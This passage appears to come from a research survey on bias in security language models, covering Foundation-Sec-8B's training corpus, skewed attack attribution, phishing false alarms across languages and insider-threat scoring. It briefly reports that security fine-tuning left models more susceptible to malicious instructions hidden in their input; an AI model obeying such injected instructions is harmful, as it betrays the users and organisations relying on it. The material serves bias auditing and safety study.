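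Le Beux and colleagues suggest that specialised text may contain fewer stereotypes. That is plausible, but they did not test the model FinBERT was built on, so they could not measure the effect of the financial training. FinBERT was also the only encoder among the eleven models, and Zhou and colleagues found that size and training objective help predict how biased a masked-word model is. A score of 50 per cent could also mean that a model has learned nothing about Igbo or Kikuyu people, in which case it might still work badly for them.

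Other work on finance did find unequal treatment. In *Towards a more efficient bias detection in financial language models*, Hadj Kacem, Khanfir and Papadakis (2026) altered demographic details in about 17,000 sentences from financial news and ran the original and altered versions through five financial models. All five showed bias, in 0.6 to 6 per cent of cases when one attribute changed. These figures don't show whether financial training raised or lowered the rate. Even a rate of 1 per cent could matter in security, where a system may process millions of messages.

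Some of the bias in a specialised model may be inherited. Jentzsch and Turan (2023), in *Gender Bias in BERT*, compared 63 classifiers of film reviews and traced their gender bias mainly to the public BERT models they started from, and less to the reviews. Giving a general model security instructions instead of training it further doesn't avoid this problem. Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, found that a general model's biases largely carried over when users adapted it with prompts. None of the prompts they tried for reducing bias worked consistently.

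Researchers have studied harms other than social bias that result from training on security data. *CyberLLMInstruct* (2025) reports that fine-tuning general models on such data made them more vulnerable to malicious instructions hidden in their input and more likely to disclose sensitive information. Researchers could use the same before-and-after design to measure social bias by adding a stereotype test and a set of matched emails or alerts.

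However, they would need to train each model several times. Yahia and colleagues compared ten general models that differed only in the random numbers used in training. The overall scores on one stereotype test varied by about 4 points, but the scores for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19. If a single security model scored 10 points worse than its base on one kind of stereotype, the difference might therefore be due to chance.

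## Foundation-Sec-8B and how text selection decides whose attacks a model knows

Cisco built Foundation-Sec-8B in 2025 by further pre-training Meta's general-purpose Llama 3.1-8B on about 5.1 billion tokens of security text. With CySecBERT and DarkBERT, the main worry was that a model would learn hostile associations from tweets and dark-web pages. Cisco's corpus probably contains more professional writing, so coverage bias is the more likely problem. For example, the corpus may include hundreds of reports on attacks against banks and ministries but very few on attacks against activists.

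### How Cisco built the corpus

*Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* (Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues, 2025) describes each step of the work but doesn't break down the text by language, region, author or victim. The following account of who could be left out is therefore an inference from the design. Suppose a digital-rights group in Mexico publishes a report in Spanish about spyware on a journalist's phone, with a shorter English version on the same website.

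The team started a crawler on a range of security sites. It saved each page it visited, but followed a page's links only if the page passed a test of relevance to security. The crawler would reach the Mexican group's site only if every page leading to it passed that test. Security companies probably link to each other often, while a human rights group may get most of its links from pages about politics or the law, whose links the crawler would not follow. The team also wrote programs to collect text from sites it already knew to be good, which mainly helps well-known sources.

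The first relevance test passed any page that contained at least one of about 800 security terms and acronyms. This let in many irrelevant pages, but the test could still reject advice for activists that refers to "someone reading my messages" and uses no technical terms.

The team then trained a small classifier on 26,000 documents, half of them about security. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a low-cost Google model, labeled the documents, so its judgments about what counts as cybersecurity helped shape the corpus. It might have accepted a technical analysis of the spyware but rejected an article about the journalist's arrest as politics. The classifier reached an F1 score of 0.924 on unseen documents. If it made about as many misses as false alarms, it rejected roughly one relevant page in thirteen. Losses spread evenly would matter little, but the classifier could have rejected mostly unusual pages,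 such as those by lawyers or aid workers.

A language filter came next, and Kassianik and colleagues call the resulting model "monolingual". This filter would almost certainly remove the Spanish report. The team also found that a widely used English filter, at the setting chosen for a large public web collection, rejected good English descriptions of software flaws because code and abbreviations made them look foreign. An English report full of Amharic names and quoted Arabic messages could be rejected for a similar reason.

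Kassianik and colleagues checked their filters on 1,000 sample documents. They found that some filters rejected valuable pages, and abandoned most of the simple rules for spotting low-quality text. However, they checked only whether the filters kept good security pages in general, and did not compare pages about different victims or regions.

Finally, the team removed repeated paragraphs and personal information, and gave extra weight to text about attackers' tactics and techniques. Removing repeated paragraphs doesn't reduce the coverage of a famous attack that forty companies each describe in their own words. The extra weight favours attacks that give an analyst a lot of technique to describe over simpler ones, such as an email that tricks an activist into typing her password on a fake page.

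The pipeline reduced four tebibytes of raw material to just under 25 GiB of text, or about 0.6 per cent. Some of what it removed was web-page code, but it also discarded about 90 per cent of the files, most of which were presumably irrelevant or unusable.

The finished model answered 66 per cent of multiple-choice questions on threat intelligence correctly, compared with 62 per cent for Llama 3.1-8B. It identified the underlying weakness in 72 per cent of software flaws, against 63 per cent for Llama. Neither test compares victims or regions.

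### Whose attacks companies write about

Even a perfect crawler can collect only published text. *A tale of two cybers*, by Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay, examined 700 public reports on targeted attacks from 2009 to 2018. Security companies wrote 629 of them, and independent research centres such as Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto wrote the other 71. The researchers expected companies to favour new techniques, prominent victims and notorious attackers, because public reports mainly advertise paid services. Charities, activists and journalists, whom the study groups as civil society, can seldom afford those services.

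Of the commercial reports, 82 (13 per cent) discussed an attack on civil society, and 22 made it their main subject. Eight commercial reports tracked the use of commercial spyware against particular targets, and two of those mentioned civil society. Over roughly the same period, the number of countries where Citizen Lab detected spyware infrastructure grew from 12 to 51. The commercial reports described three attacks on civil society in Africa, all in Egypt, and none in South America. The much smaller set of independent reports described twelve in Africa and six in South and Central America.

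The 13 per cent figure alone does not prove under-reporting, because nobody knows what share of all attacks hit civil society. The evidence on APT28, a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence, is stronger. Citizen Lab found that civil society made up 21 per cent of the targets in one of the group's phishing campaigns, just behind governments at 24 per cent. SecureWorks, a security company, put the share at 36 per cent in a similar campaign. Yet only 15 of the 57 commercial reports on APT28 mentioned civil society, and two gave it priority.

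Commercial reports can miss cheap attacks entirely. Citizen Lab described a campaign against Tibetan activists that cost the attacker about $1,000, and no company reported on it. One company wrote about the same attacker six months after Citizen Lab's report, but by then the attacker was using more sophisticated methods. Five commercial reports covered Tropic Trooper, another group that attacked Tibetans. None mentioned civil society, although one listed a domain with "tibetnews" in its name among the technical evidence.

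Deibert directs Citizen Lab, and all three of the study's detailed cases come from its reports. Independent centres also choose to study civil society, so their reports are not a neutral sample, as Maschmeyer and colleagues acknowledge. These limits make the size of the gap uncertain, but they don't explain why companies left out known victims of groups they were already writing about.

Later work supports the general point without repeating the count. Oppenheimer (2024), in *How the process of discovering cyberattacks biases our understanding of cybersecurity*, measured how long attacks by or against the governments of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand took to become public. He argues that unreported attacks probably resemble those that took longest to surface, which are least likely to come from non-state groups or to aim at knocking a service offline. Quiet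 spying by states is therefore likely to be underrepresented in the public record. Spyware on an activist's phone fits this description, though his data concern governments.

### Which states the reports blame

Maschmeyer and colleagues also counted which governments the reports linked to attacks on civil society.

| Suspected government | Commercial reports | Independent reports |
|---|---|---|
| China, Russia or Iran | 35 | 6 |
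| Any other | 5 (Vietnam, North Korea, Lebanon) | 11 (Ethiopia, Mexico, Kazakhstan and four Gulf states) |

A larger collection shows a similar imbalance for attacks of all kinds. In *A Decade-long Landscape of Advanced Persistent Threats*, Yuldoshkhujaev, Jeon and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,509 reports from 2014 to 2023 and used a language model to extract many of the details. Among the most active countries, China appeared as the attacker in 232 cases, Russia in 229 and Iran in 125. Reports of Chinese attacks on the United States outnumbered reports of American attacks on China by 31 to 1. The researchers take this to mean that China carried out 31 times as many attacks. They acknowledge that their sources may have selection biases, but consider the sample representative.

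Much of the imbalance is probably real. Maschmeyer and colleagues accept that China, Russia and Iran may be the main attackers of civil society, and independent centres blame them too. But most threat-intelligence companies have their headquarters in North America, and their customers want to know about the states most likely to attack them. An American company also has little commercial reason to expose an American operation. The longest campaign in the larger collection lasted 1,766 days, and its suspected source was the United States. One case is weak evidence, but it is consistent with Oppenheimer's argument about attacks that are slow to surface. Kaspersky, a Russian company, is one of the main sources for that collection, so it is not purely Western.

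Attributing an attack also requires judgement. According to *The Attribution Story of WhisperGate* (2025), attribution combines technical investigation with geopolitical interpretation, and several groups often use the same tools, such as Cobalt Strike. When the technical evidence is weak, an analyst's expectations about who usually attacks matter more.

A language model could learn those expectations from the number of reports. Suppose state A carries out three times as many attacks as state B, but published reports attribute 31 times as many to A as to B. An investigator finds evidence that is five times as likely to appear if B was responsible than if A was. Combined with the true ratio, the evidence gives odds of 5 to 3 that B did it. Combined with the published ratio, it gives odds of 31 to 5 that A did it, a probability of about 86 per cent. Language models do not carry out this calculation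 explicitly, but how often words appear together in the training text affects their predictions.

Attributions can also influence which software flaws an organisation repairs. *A Relevance Model for Threat-Centric Ranking of Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities* (2024) describes a method that extracts each hacking group's country from MITRE's written descriptions to help rank flaws. If an organisation uses such a method to prioritise flaws that particular countries exploit, governments missing from the descriptions will not affect the ranking. A government that rents spyware from a private company may never appear in the descriptions as a hacking group.

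### Tests of attribution and national bias

Researchers have tested how well language models attribute attacks, but nobody seems to have measured whether the models wrongly blame some countries more often than others. *AURA* (2025) tested four general models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's first answer named the right country in 83 per cent of cases, and the right country was always among its first two answers. A biased model could achieve such a score if most of the test attacks came from the countries it tends to blame. An auditor would need to count how often the model wrongly blamed each country.

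Meng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence*, tested general models and security models, including Foundation-Sec. The general models scored between 0.53 and 0.89 on linking an attack to the right group, and the security models between 0.41 and 0.77. On the harder task of recognising false flags, which are clues that attackers plant to incriminate somebody else, the best general model reached an F1 of 0.68 and the best security model 0.58. These results show that a security model can be poor at identifying who is responsible, but not that security training made attribution worse, because the general models were often much larger. The scores are not broken down by country, so they do not measure national bias.

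Meng and colleagues also argue that relying too heavily on certain sources does little direct harm to attribution, which depends more on attackers' behaviour and equipment. They accept that it can do indirect harm by distorting the background information a model receives first.

General models show national bias on other subjects. *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* (Choi, Choi and Jang, 2026) reports five tests of four models, using 722 UN Security Council records. It defines an unbiased result for each test, in some cases from how countries had voted. Compared with those baselines, the models leaned against China and Russia and in favour of Britain, France and the United States.

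*Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) comes closer to social bias, because it concerns individuals. Four general models agreed less with the same statement when the prompt attributed it to a person from China. Agreement fell by about 6 per cent for DeepSeek Reasoner, itself a Chinese model. Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025), in *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, found that simple prompts for reducing bias had a limited effect on how models interpreted historical disputes.

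None of these three experiments involved cyberattacks. Meng and colleagues ran a kind of counterfactual test on threat intelligence, changing details such as the date or the victim's industry. An auditor could similarly change the nationality of an employee mentioned in an incident report and compare which countries Foundation-Sec and Llama 3.1-8B attribute the attack to.

### How an activist's report could end up at the bottom of the queue

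Suppose a university's IT desk uses a version of Foundation-Sec to summarise incident reports and suggest the order in which to handle them. A student who runs a video channel mocking a foreign government reports an odd text message about a parcel. The message links to spyware, but the student doesn't mention a known hacking group in the report, and only one phone is affected.

If the training text contains few similar cases, the nearest match is an ordinary parcel scam. The model labels the report "probable consumer phishing" and ranks it 140th out of 200. Attempts to break into the university's research servers rank much higher, partly because they resemble attacks that companies have described many times. The staff get through sixty reports that day. Meanwhile, the attacker reads the student's messages and learns the names of her contacts in the country she criticises.

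Nobody appears to have documented such a case involving a security model, but the threat to the student is realistic. In 2018 Citizen Lab reported that Pegasus, spyware sold only to governments, had infected the phone of Omar Abdulaziz, a Saudi dissident studying in Canada. He had been working on an opposition campaign with the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, who was murdered in the Saudi consulate in Istanbul the day after the report. Maschmeyer and colleagues note that the reasons for killing Khashoggi are unknown.

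Cisco or one of its customers could check for this problem with a counterfactual test, giving the model two versions of a report that differ only in whether the victim is an activist or a bank executive. If the model consistently ranked the activist's version lower, the auditor could ask security staff who work with activists whether the difference was justified.

The gap might be small. News coverage of Pegasus was probably in Llama's original training data, and Foundation-Sec kept most of Llama's general knowledge. It scored 59.3 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of school and university subjects, compared with Llama's 61.7. The model may therefore contain more information about spyware than its security corpus would suggest.

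### Real risk and the use of current reports

The argument that uneven coverage reflects uneven risk is reasonable when the user is a bank, which benefits from a model that knows a lot about attacks on banks. It is weaker for a university or a charity, because the number of published reports depends on what companies choose to publish as well as on how often attacks happen. Even an accurate average would understate the danger to a student whom a foreign government wants to silence, and a count of reports does not measure how much an attack could harm her.

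Another reply is that a model doesn't have to be trained on every kind of attack, because retrieval could fill some gaps. Software searches a collection of current reports and adds the relevant ones to the model's input, which requires no retraining. Citizen Lab had published a report on the $1,000 campaign against Tibetans, so a system that searched its website could have found that report.

The choice of sources still matters. Meng and colleagues describe a system that looked up a flaw in Google's Pixel phones. The system relied mainly on English-language feeds from North American companies and missed attacks exploiting the flaw in Southeast Asia, which local emergency response teams and Android security blogs had documented. It then grouped the flaw with problems affecting servers.

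The remedies they tested included retrieving text from several publishers, giving rarely covered regions and attackers more weight in retrieval, and instructing the model to justify its conclusions with evidence.

| Share of cases with the error | No remedy | Better retrieval | Retrieval and instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance on skewed sources, general models | 7.7% | 2.2% | 1.9% |
| Reliance on skewed sources, security models | 4.7% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
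| Predicting a common threat instead of the real one, general models | 22.7% | 18.5% | 9.6% |
| Predicting a common threat instead of the real one, security models | 24.1% | 19.6% | 10.6% |

Better retrieval removed most of the errors that came from skewed sources, but only about a fifth of those in which a model mistook an unusual threat for a common one, such as labelling a program that steals banking details as ransomware. Meng and colleagues did not measure harm to particular groups, but the same kind of mistake would affect the student's report. If the model has already classified her message as a parcel scam, the software may search for parcel scams and never find the reports on spyware.

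## Phishing detection and false alarms by language

Phishing emails trick people into revealing passwords, sending money or opening malware. Many companies now use language models to catch them, but these models can also flag harmless emails as attacks. *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues, 2025) tested three general models in four languages. Claude Sonnet 4 flagged 2.4 per cent of legitimate emails in English and 30.6 per cent when the same emails were in Bangla.

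### The multilingual test

The researchers took 190 legitimate emails and 10 phishing emails from a public collection, a mix meant to reflect the small share of phishing in real mail. They translated the emails into Bangla, Chinese and Hindi using "controlled translation prompts", which suggests that they used a language model, though they don't name it. After removing emails without usable text, they had 170 legitimate and 9 phishing emails in each language, and asked each model to label every email as phishing or safe.

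The results include the false positive rate (the share of legitimate emails that a model flags), recall (the share of phishing emails it flags), and precision (the share of flagged emails that are phishing).

In English, Claude flagged 12 emails, 8 of them phishing and 4 legitimate. Its false positive rate was 4/170 (2.4 per cent), its recall 8/9 (88.9 per cent) and its precision 8/12 (66.7 per cent). In Bangla, it flagged 61 emails, including all 9 phishing emails and 52 legitimate ones. Recall rose to 100 per cent, but the false positive rate rose to 52/170 (30.6 per cent) and precision fell to 9/61 (14.8 per cent). Hasan and colleagues give only percentages for this test, but these counts reproduce all of them.

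| Legitimate emails flagged, out of 170 | English | Bangla | Chinese | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 (2.4%) | 52 (30.6%) | 29 (17.1%) | 42 (24.7%) |
| GPT-4o | 17 (10.0%) | 22 (12.9%) | 24 (14.1%) | 24 (14.1%) |
| Grok-3 | 41 (24.1%) | 75 (44.1%) | 76 (44.7%) | 70 (41.2%) |

Claude raised the fewest false alarms in English but more than GPT-4o in every other language tested. A company that chose its filter by English false alarms alone would have picked Claude, even though GPT-4o would have raised fewer for its Bangla-speaking customers.

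Claude flagged four of the 170 legitimate emails as phishing in English and 52 after translation. At least 48 emails therefore went from "safe" to "phishing", far too many to attribute to chance, but the set is too small to measure the increase precisely. The counts are consistent with true rates of about 1 to 6 per cent in English and about 24 to 38 per cent after translation. The paper reports an average increase of 904 per cent for Claude across the three translations, calculated from a baseline of those four English emails.

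GPT-4o flagged five more emails in Bangla than in English, which could easily be noise. Even if those five were the only verdicts that changed, all five would change in the same direction by chance one time in sixteen.

The test provides very little information about missed attacks because it uses only nine phishing emails. Each miss lowers recall by 11 points, and every model caught eight or nine in every language. These figures can't show whether Bangla speakers get better or worse protection from phishing than English speakers. False alarm rates also depend on which emails a researcher picks. *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, raised no false alarms on a different set of 381 emails.

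### Why the models flagged more

Weaker ability in Bangla is probably not the whole explanation. Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, gave models the same 250 school maths problems in eleven languages. GPT-5 at first scored 17.6 points lower in French than in English. The gap shrank to 1.2 points after the researchers corrected mistranslated questions and fixed a program that misread numbers written in the French style. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the successor to the model in the phishing test, scored 99.2 per cent in Bangla after the corrections and 99.6 per cent in English. Still, a model can be good at maths in Bangla without knowing how a Bangladeshi supplier normally writes to a customer.

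Translation errors may have contributed. The maths problems contained errors even though professionals had translated them, and Hasan and colleagues describe only one quality check, removing emails without text. A routine note between English-speaking colleagues might also look odd in Bangla, with English names and links and phrases that Bangla speakers don't use at work. If so, emails originally written in Bangla would set off fewer false alarms than the translated ones did, but measuring the difference would require collecting such emails.

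The instructions given to a model can also make it more suspicious. Two of the three prompts in the study list grammatical errors among the signs of phishing, though the paper does not specify which prompt produced the multilingual results. In a separate test on 200 emails, Grok-3's precision rose from 0.343 to 0.714 when the researchers replaced a prompt with such a list with a plain request to classify the email. Its recall fell from 0.975 to 0.65, so it also missed more attacks. Grammar was one of five signs on the list, so the test can't show how much it contributed to these changes.

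Security researchers have long treated unusual English as a warning sign. *Modeling Coherency in Generated Emails by Leveraging Deep Neural Learners* (2020) lists non-English words, such as "societe" and "Transaktionen", among the common cues. One of the prompts tried in *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection* (Topcuoglu, Akhavani and colleagues, 2026) includes "Poor Grammar or Spelling".

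Nationality can also enter through the labels. *Analysis and prevention of AI-based phishing email attacks* (2024) trains a classifier with "Nigerian phishing" as one of its categories. It suggests that these emails use short words because many came from countries where English is not the formal language, but English is Nigeria's official language. A detector trained on this category could learn features of Nigerian English along with features of fraud, and so treat nationalities unequally without receiving nationality as an input.

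Bad grammar has probably become a weaker sign of fraud, because attackers can use a chatbot to correct their English. *SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites an industry report in which 82.6 per cent of phishing emails showed signs of AI use. A filter that still penalises clumsy English will therefore catch fewer attackers than it used to, but it will still flag honest people who write that way.

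### Tests that change only the writer

The clearest evidence of social bias would come from a counterfactual test that keeps the links, requests and sender address the same and changes only the sender's name, nationality or command of English. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published such a test of a phishing detector.

An experiment by Hasan and colleagues comes fairly close to testing whether models raise more false alarms on non-native English. They had GPT-4o rewrite 189 phishing emails in professional language with better grammar, keeping the meaning and every request. Claude missed 24 of the rewritten emails but only one of the originals. GPT-4o missed eight rewritten emails and no originals, and Grok-3 caught everything. The rewriting changed the tone as well as the grammar, so better grammar may not explain all the extra misses. The researchers also did not test the reverse,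 which would mean taking legitimate emails and adding the mistakes that a Polish or Tamil speaker typically makes.

In *Bias Detection and Mitigation in Zero-Shot Spam Classification using LLMs*, Salemi, Gupta and Purohit tested Llama 3 for bias by comparing kinds of words rather than groups of people. Harmless YouTube comments with sad words tended to get higher spam scores than other harmless comments, but this finding is tentative because the set had only 37 harmless comments with sad words. The researchers also considered words about religion, which would have brought the test closer to social bias, but they kept only the four of their seven categories that had enough messages.

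Methods for a proper test already exist. *A Study of Nationality Bias in Names and Perplexity* (Barriere and Cifuentes, 2024) made small changes to real tweets and found that certain country names could change hate-speech predictions by up to 23 per cent. An auditor could sign 1,000 legitimate emails "Emma Clarke", sign the same emails "Oluwaseun Adeyemi", and count how many verdicts change.

Outsiders can also audit filters that are already in use. *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms* (2022) compares how much campaign mail from the American left and right went to spam, using 22 accounts at each of several email services. Yahoo marked 14.2 per cent more of the left's emails as spam. The same design would work for job applications written in two varieties of English.

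### Who pays for a false alarm

*Towards Text-based Phishing Detection* (2021) makes the usual argument for tolerating false alarms, that one missed phishing email may cost an organisation more than one legitimate email flagged as dangerous. That is often true for the organisation, but it leaves out the sender, who may never learn that a filter stopped the message. A job applicant may assume the employer wasn't interested. A small supplier whose invoice is blocked may wait three weeks for payment, then have its reminder blocked too. If staff do find the email, they may question the supplier in a way they wouldn't question others.

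Recipients are also harmed when genuine emails go astray. IT-Online, a South African trade publication, mentions ignored HR deadlines and lost sales. Security staff may also stop trusting the alerts. Phishing made up 5 per cent of the emails in the multilingual test, and a lower share would make precision worse. If 100 of every 10,000 Bangla emails were phishing and Claude performed as it did in the test, it would flag all 100, along with about 3,030 legitimate emails, so only 3 per cent of its alerts would be correct. In English the figure would be about 28 per cent. An analyst who learns that Bangla alerts are nearly always wrong may stop reading them, which would leave Bangla-speaking staff less protected from real attacks.

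A company that tracked only overall accuracy could easily overlook the false alarms in Bangla. Claude's accuracy was 97.2 per cent in English and 70.9 per cent in Bangla. If 95 per cent of the company's email were in English and 5 per cent in Bangla, overall accuracy would be 95.9 per cent, about one point below the English figure. The filter would still stop almost a third of legitimate Bangla emails.

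Published scores can hide a gap between languages in the same way. *ChatSpamDetector* (Koide, Fukushi and colleagues, 2024) reported 99.70 per cent accuracy for a detector based on GPT-4, or about six errors in 2,010 emails. Of the 1,000 legitimate emails, 895 were in English and 25 in Romanian. If all six misclassified emails had been legitimate Romanian ones, the detector would have blocked 24 per cent of that group with the same overall accuracy.

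### Newer models and security-trained detectors

Newer models have replaced all three models in the multilingual test, and nobody seems to have repeated the test on them. In the closest recent study, commissioned by the software company ImproveIT Solutions, Tuzhykov (2026, *SITO*) used 2,332 machine-written messages to test a commercial system that screens messages for fraud and abuse.

| Harmless messages | False positive rate | Plausible range |
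|---|---|---|
| English | 1.3% | 0.7–2.4% |
| Written in Ukrainian | 4.3% | 2.1–8.7% |
| Translated from English into Ukrainian | 0.8% | 0.1–4.6% |
| Surzhyk, a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian | 0% | 0–7.6% |

The ranges overlap, and the higher Ukrainian rate comes from just seven messages, so the differences may be due to chance. But the results count against the idea that any language other than English will produce many more false alarms. They also suggest that translating test messages doesn't always exaggerate the problem, since the translated messages had the lower rate here.

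In *JEV vs. LLMs*, Malik, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) tested four current systems, including Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The most accurate was Jev 1.13, a model that returns a decision and a confidence value instead of prose. Based on its published scores, it flagged about 290 of 760 legitimate emails, or 38 per cent. The systems saw the sender's address, the subject line and a few other details, including a count of spelling errors, but not the body of the email, so the rate is not comparable with Claude's. The data did not record the language of each email, so nobody can use it to check whether people writing in a second language were flagged more often.

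Specialised training does not guarantee fewer false alarms. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026) compared GPT-5 and two Llama models with a Mistral model fine-tuned to detect fraud. The general models missed many scams but raised relatively few false alarms, while the fraud model raised many.

No one appears to have published false positive rates by language for a phishing detector built on CySecBERT, DarkBERT or Foundation-Sec-8B. Cisco's text filter kept only English, which gives some reason to expect that further training would help Foundation-Sec less in Bangla than in English.

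### Separate thresholds and more training data

Many filters give each email a score and flag those above a threshold. If harmless Bangla emails tend to score higher than harmless English ones, a company could flag English emails above 50 and Bangla emails only above 80, with the thresholds chosen so that both groups have the same false positive rate. This needs no retraining, but the filter would miss more phishing in Bangla, and attackers might switch to Bangla once they noticed. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how much recall falls, and measuring that takes far more than nine phishing emails.

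Thresholds also depend on reliable confidence scores. Jev had the best-calibrated scores in the comparison by Malik and colleagues, but even these were off by 16 percentage points on average. And a company needs labelled emails in each language to set the thresholds. *Short Message Service (SMS) Phishing Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a review of research on phishing by text message, found that good public test sets are still mostly in English.

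More training data in the neglected language can reduce errors without lowering recall. *Phishing detection on webpages in European non-English languages based on machine learning* (Komosný, 2025) presents a detector for webpages in Europe's smaller languages that cut false positives by up to a factor of ten. For *PhishLLM*, Meléndez, Ptaszynski and Masui trained email detectors on different mixtures of Japanese and English. Two multilingual encoders did best in both languages when 30 to 40 per cent of the emails were Japanese. Models made specifically for Japanese got worse at English as the Japanese share grew, so adding data for one group can make detection worse for another. The Japanese emails were generated by models that had in some cases learned from just 20 real phishing emails, and a detector trained on them might still flag legitimate emails written by Japanese people.

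Neither remedy does much to help someone who writes to a British employer in imperfect English, because the filter treats that email as English. A company could instead remove grammar and spelling from the warning signs listed in its prompt, run last month's emails through the filter again, and count how many legitimate emails it no longer flags and how many attacks it now misses.

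## Insider-threat detection and which employees get flagged

Insider-threat software looks for employees and contractors who misuse their access to an organisation's systems, and for accounts that an outsider has taken over. A false alarm can put an innocent employee under investigation, whereas one from a phishing filter delays an email. Google says it checks whether its system flags certain kinds of employee too often, but it has not published the results. Research on language models for this task relies heavily on data about invented employees, and none of it appears to compare groups.

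### How the software scores staff

Insider-threat software works mostly from logs, which record who signed in and when, which files they opened and where they sent email. It typically estimates what is normal for an employee, or for people in the same job, and gives employees higher scores the further their behaviour departs from it. Analysts then investigate the highest scores. Insider attacks are rare, so almost everyone they investigate is innocent. If a company of 10,000 people has two thieves and flags 100 employees, at least 98 of the flags are false alarms.

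Many organisations also consider personal circumstances. DISA's *Cyber Awareness Challenge 2024 Insider Threat*, training material from the US Defense Department's IT agency, lists divorce, money problems, untreated mental illness, and unreported foreign contact and travel among the warning signs.

Researchers have long used programs simpler than language models to score the emotions in employees' emails and social media posts, and in the web pages they visit. *What Do We Know About the Psychology of Insider Threats?* (2024) raises the question of how well such scores match what people feel. Language models can also combine a message, a login and a personnel record, and write an explanation for the analyst.

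Companies already sell and use such tools. Microsoft's *Investigate insider risk alerts with Security Copilot and AI agents* describes an agent that sorts alerts by urgency, using signs such as unusual downloads, communication patterns and changes of role. It can also read the files involved in an alert. An early version accepted plain-language instructions, such as to focus on people who had resigned, but *Data security alert triage agent generally available* (2025) announced that Microsoft would temporarily disable this feature. An instruction to focus on staff who visit a particular country would apply one manager's suspicion to every alert. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, OpenAI's security team traces leaks with a model that has access to employees' Slack messages and email.

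### Neutral signals that can stand in for a group

These signals can affect groups differently without mentioning religion, nationality or gender. Working hours are the clearest example. An observant Jewish employee may stop work before sunset on Friday and catch up late on Saturday, and the Ramadan login at 3:40 in the morning raises the same problem. TechRadar's *How bias can undermine insider threat monitoring*, an opinion piece by a security company's executive, gives access at unconventional hours as an example of behaviour that can attract unjustified attention.

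Comparing employees with their own past helps someone who always works nights, but it may not help someone whose hours change for a month. Alghamdi, Layeghy and Portmann (2026), in *LLMs for Zero-Shot Threat Detection via Structured Risk Indicators*, tested a system that compares each run of ten logged events with the same person's previous 500 overlapping runs, which cover about 1.5 per cent of an average user's record in their data. If an employee's hours changed for Ramadan, this history would at first contain only their ordinary hours, so the new ones could look suspicious until enough of them had been logged. Data from the same dates a year earlier would not fully solve the problem, because Ramadan begins about 11 days earlier each year.

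The Intelligence and National Security Alliance (INSA), an American association, warns in *Strategies for Addressing Bias in Insider Threat Programs* (2022) that travel can act as a proxy for ethnicity. Checks on travel to "countries of concern" can flag people who are visiting family. Logins from those countries, calls at odd hours and money sent to relatives could add to the same person's score, although they all have the same innocent cause.

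Human investigators have made similar mistakes. HSToday recounts the case of Sherry Chen, a Chinese-born American hydrologist whom the authorities falsely accused in 2014 of illegally accessing data about dams and hiding a meeting with a foreign official. No model was involved, but a model trained on past investigations could learn to repeat such suspicions. INSA notes that the US government treated homosexuality as a security risk until 1995, although nobody ever found a link to espionage.

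A model that reads messages for tone could mistake an employee's second-language writing for hostility, because it may lack the polite phrases that colleagues use. Complaints about unfair treatment carry a similar risk. In *Scalable and Ethical Insider Threat Detection through Data Synthesis and Analysis*, Gelman and Hastings (2025) had two general models and one human expert score employer reviews for "insider threat sentiment". The expert and the models all treated reports of discriminatory behaviour by an employer as a warning sign. Those reviews were anonymous, but a company that scored internal email the same way could treat people who complain of racism as potential threats.

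Part-time work can affect the score in two ways. Someone who works two days a week produces less than half as much history as a full-time colleague, so the software's baseline for them is less reliable. They may also answer messages on their days off, or late at night when their children are asleep. In many countries most part-time workers are women, so the extra alerts would fall mainly on women.

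These examples show how a gap could arise, not how large it is. Measuring it requires real flags from a real workforce.

### Google's Facade

*Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Google has used since 2018. The system is a neural network trained on access logs, not a language model. It looks for employees opening documents, database tables and internal websites that people in their position would not normally open. It cannot detect employees who steal files related to their own work, and Google relies on other defences for that.

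Facade describes the employee by job type, length of service and colleagues, which it identifies from meetings, code reviews, shared managers and cost centres. It describes the document by who has opened it before. The network converts each description into a list of numbers, and the score is the distance between the two lists. The developers trained the network without examples of real attacks, using real events as examples of normal behaviour. They made artificial anomalies by shuffling those events, such as by pairing Alice's job and colleagues with a document that Bob opened.

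Kantchelian and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, a perfectly trained model of this kind ranks events by a quantity called lift:

P(a, c) / (P(a) × P(c))

Here, a is the action, c is the employee's context, and a low lift means a high suspicion score. Suppose a design document accounts for one in 10,000 document openings at the company. On the hardware team it accounts for one in 100, so the lift is 100 and opening it looks normal. In advertising it accounts for one in a million, so the lift is 0.01 and opening it looks suspicious.

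Having an unusual job or unusual colleagues does not by itself lower the lift, because the formula divides by how common the context is. Kantchelian and colleagues conclude that the model does not unfairly single out such employees. The proof supports this for an ideal model, but a real one may make more mistakes about people whose situation appears rarely in the data.

Google's Facade also does not use document contents, event times, private meetings, personal accounts or general web browsing. The timing of the Ramadan login would therefore not raise an employee's score, and no model analyzes the tone of anyone's messages. Some differences between employees could remain. A part-time employee who attends few meetings has a less informative list of colleagues. Facade also discards suspicious-looking events when someone with similar colleagues has done much the same thing, which does not help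 an employee whose role nobody shares.

In their ethics section, Kantchelian and colleagues say they check that "certain categories of employees are not over-represented in the final detection results". They publish little else about this check.

| Part of the check | Published? |
|---|---|
| What Google compares | Yes, the make-up of the final detections |
| Which categories of employee | No |
| Where the information about categories comes from | No |
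| How large a difference counts as over-representation | No |
| Number of detections, and results for each category | No |
| Detailed method | Only inside Google |

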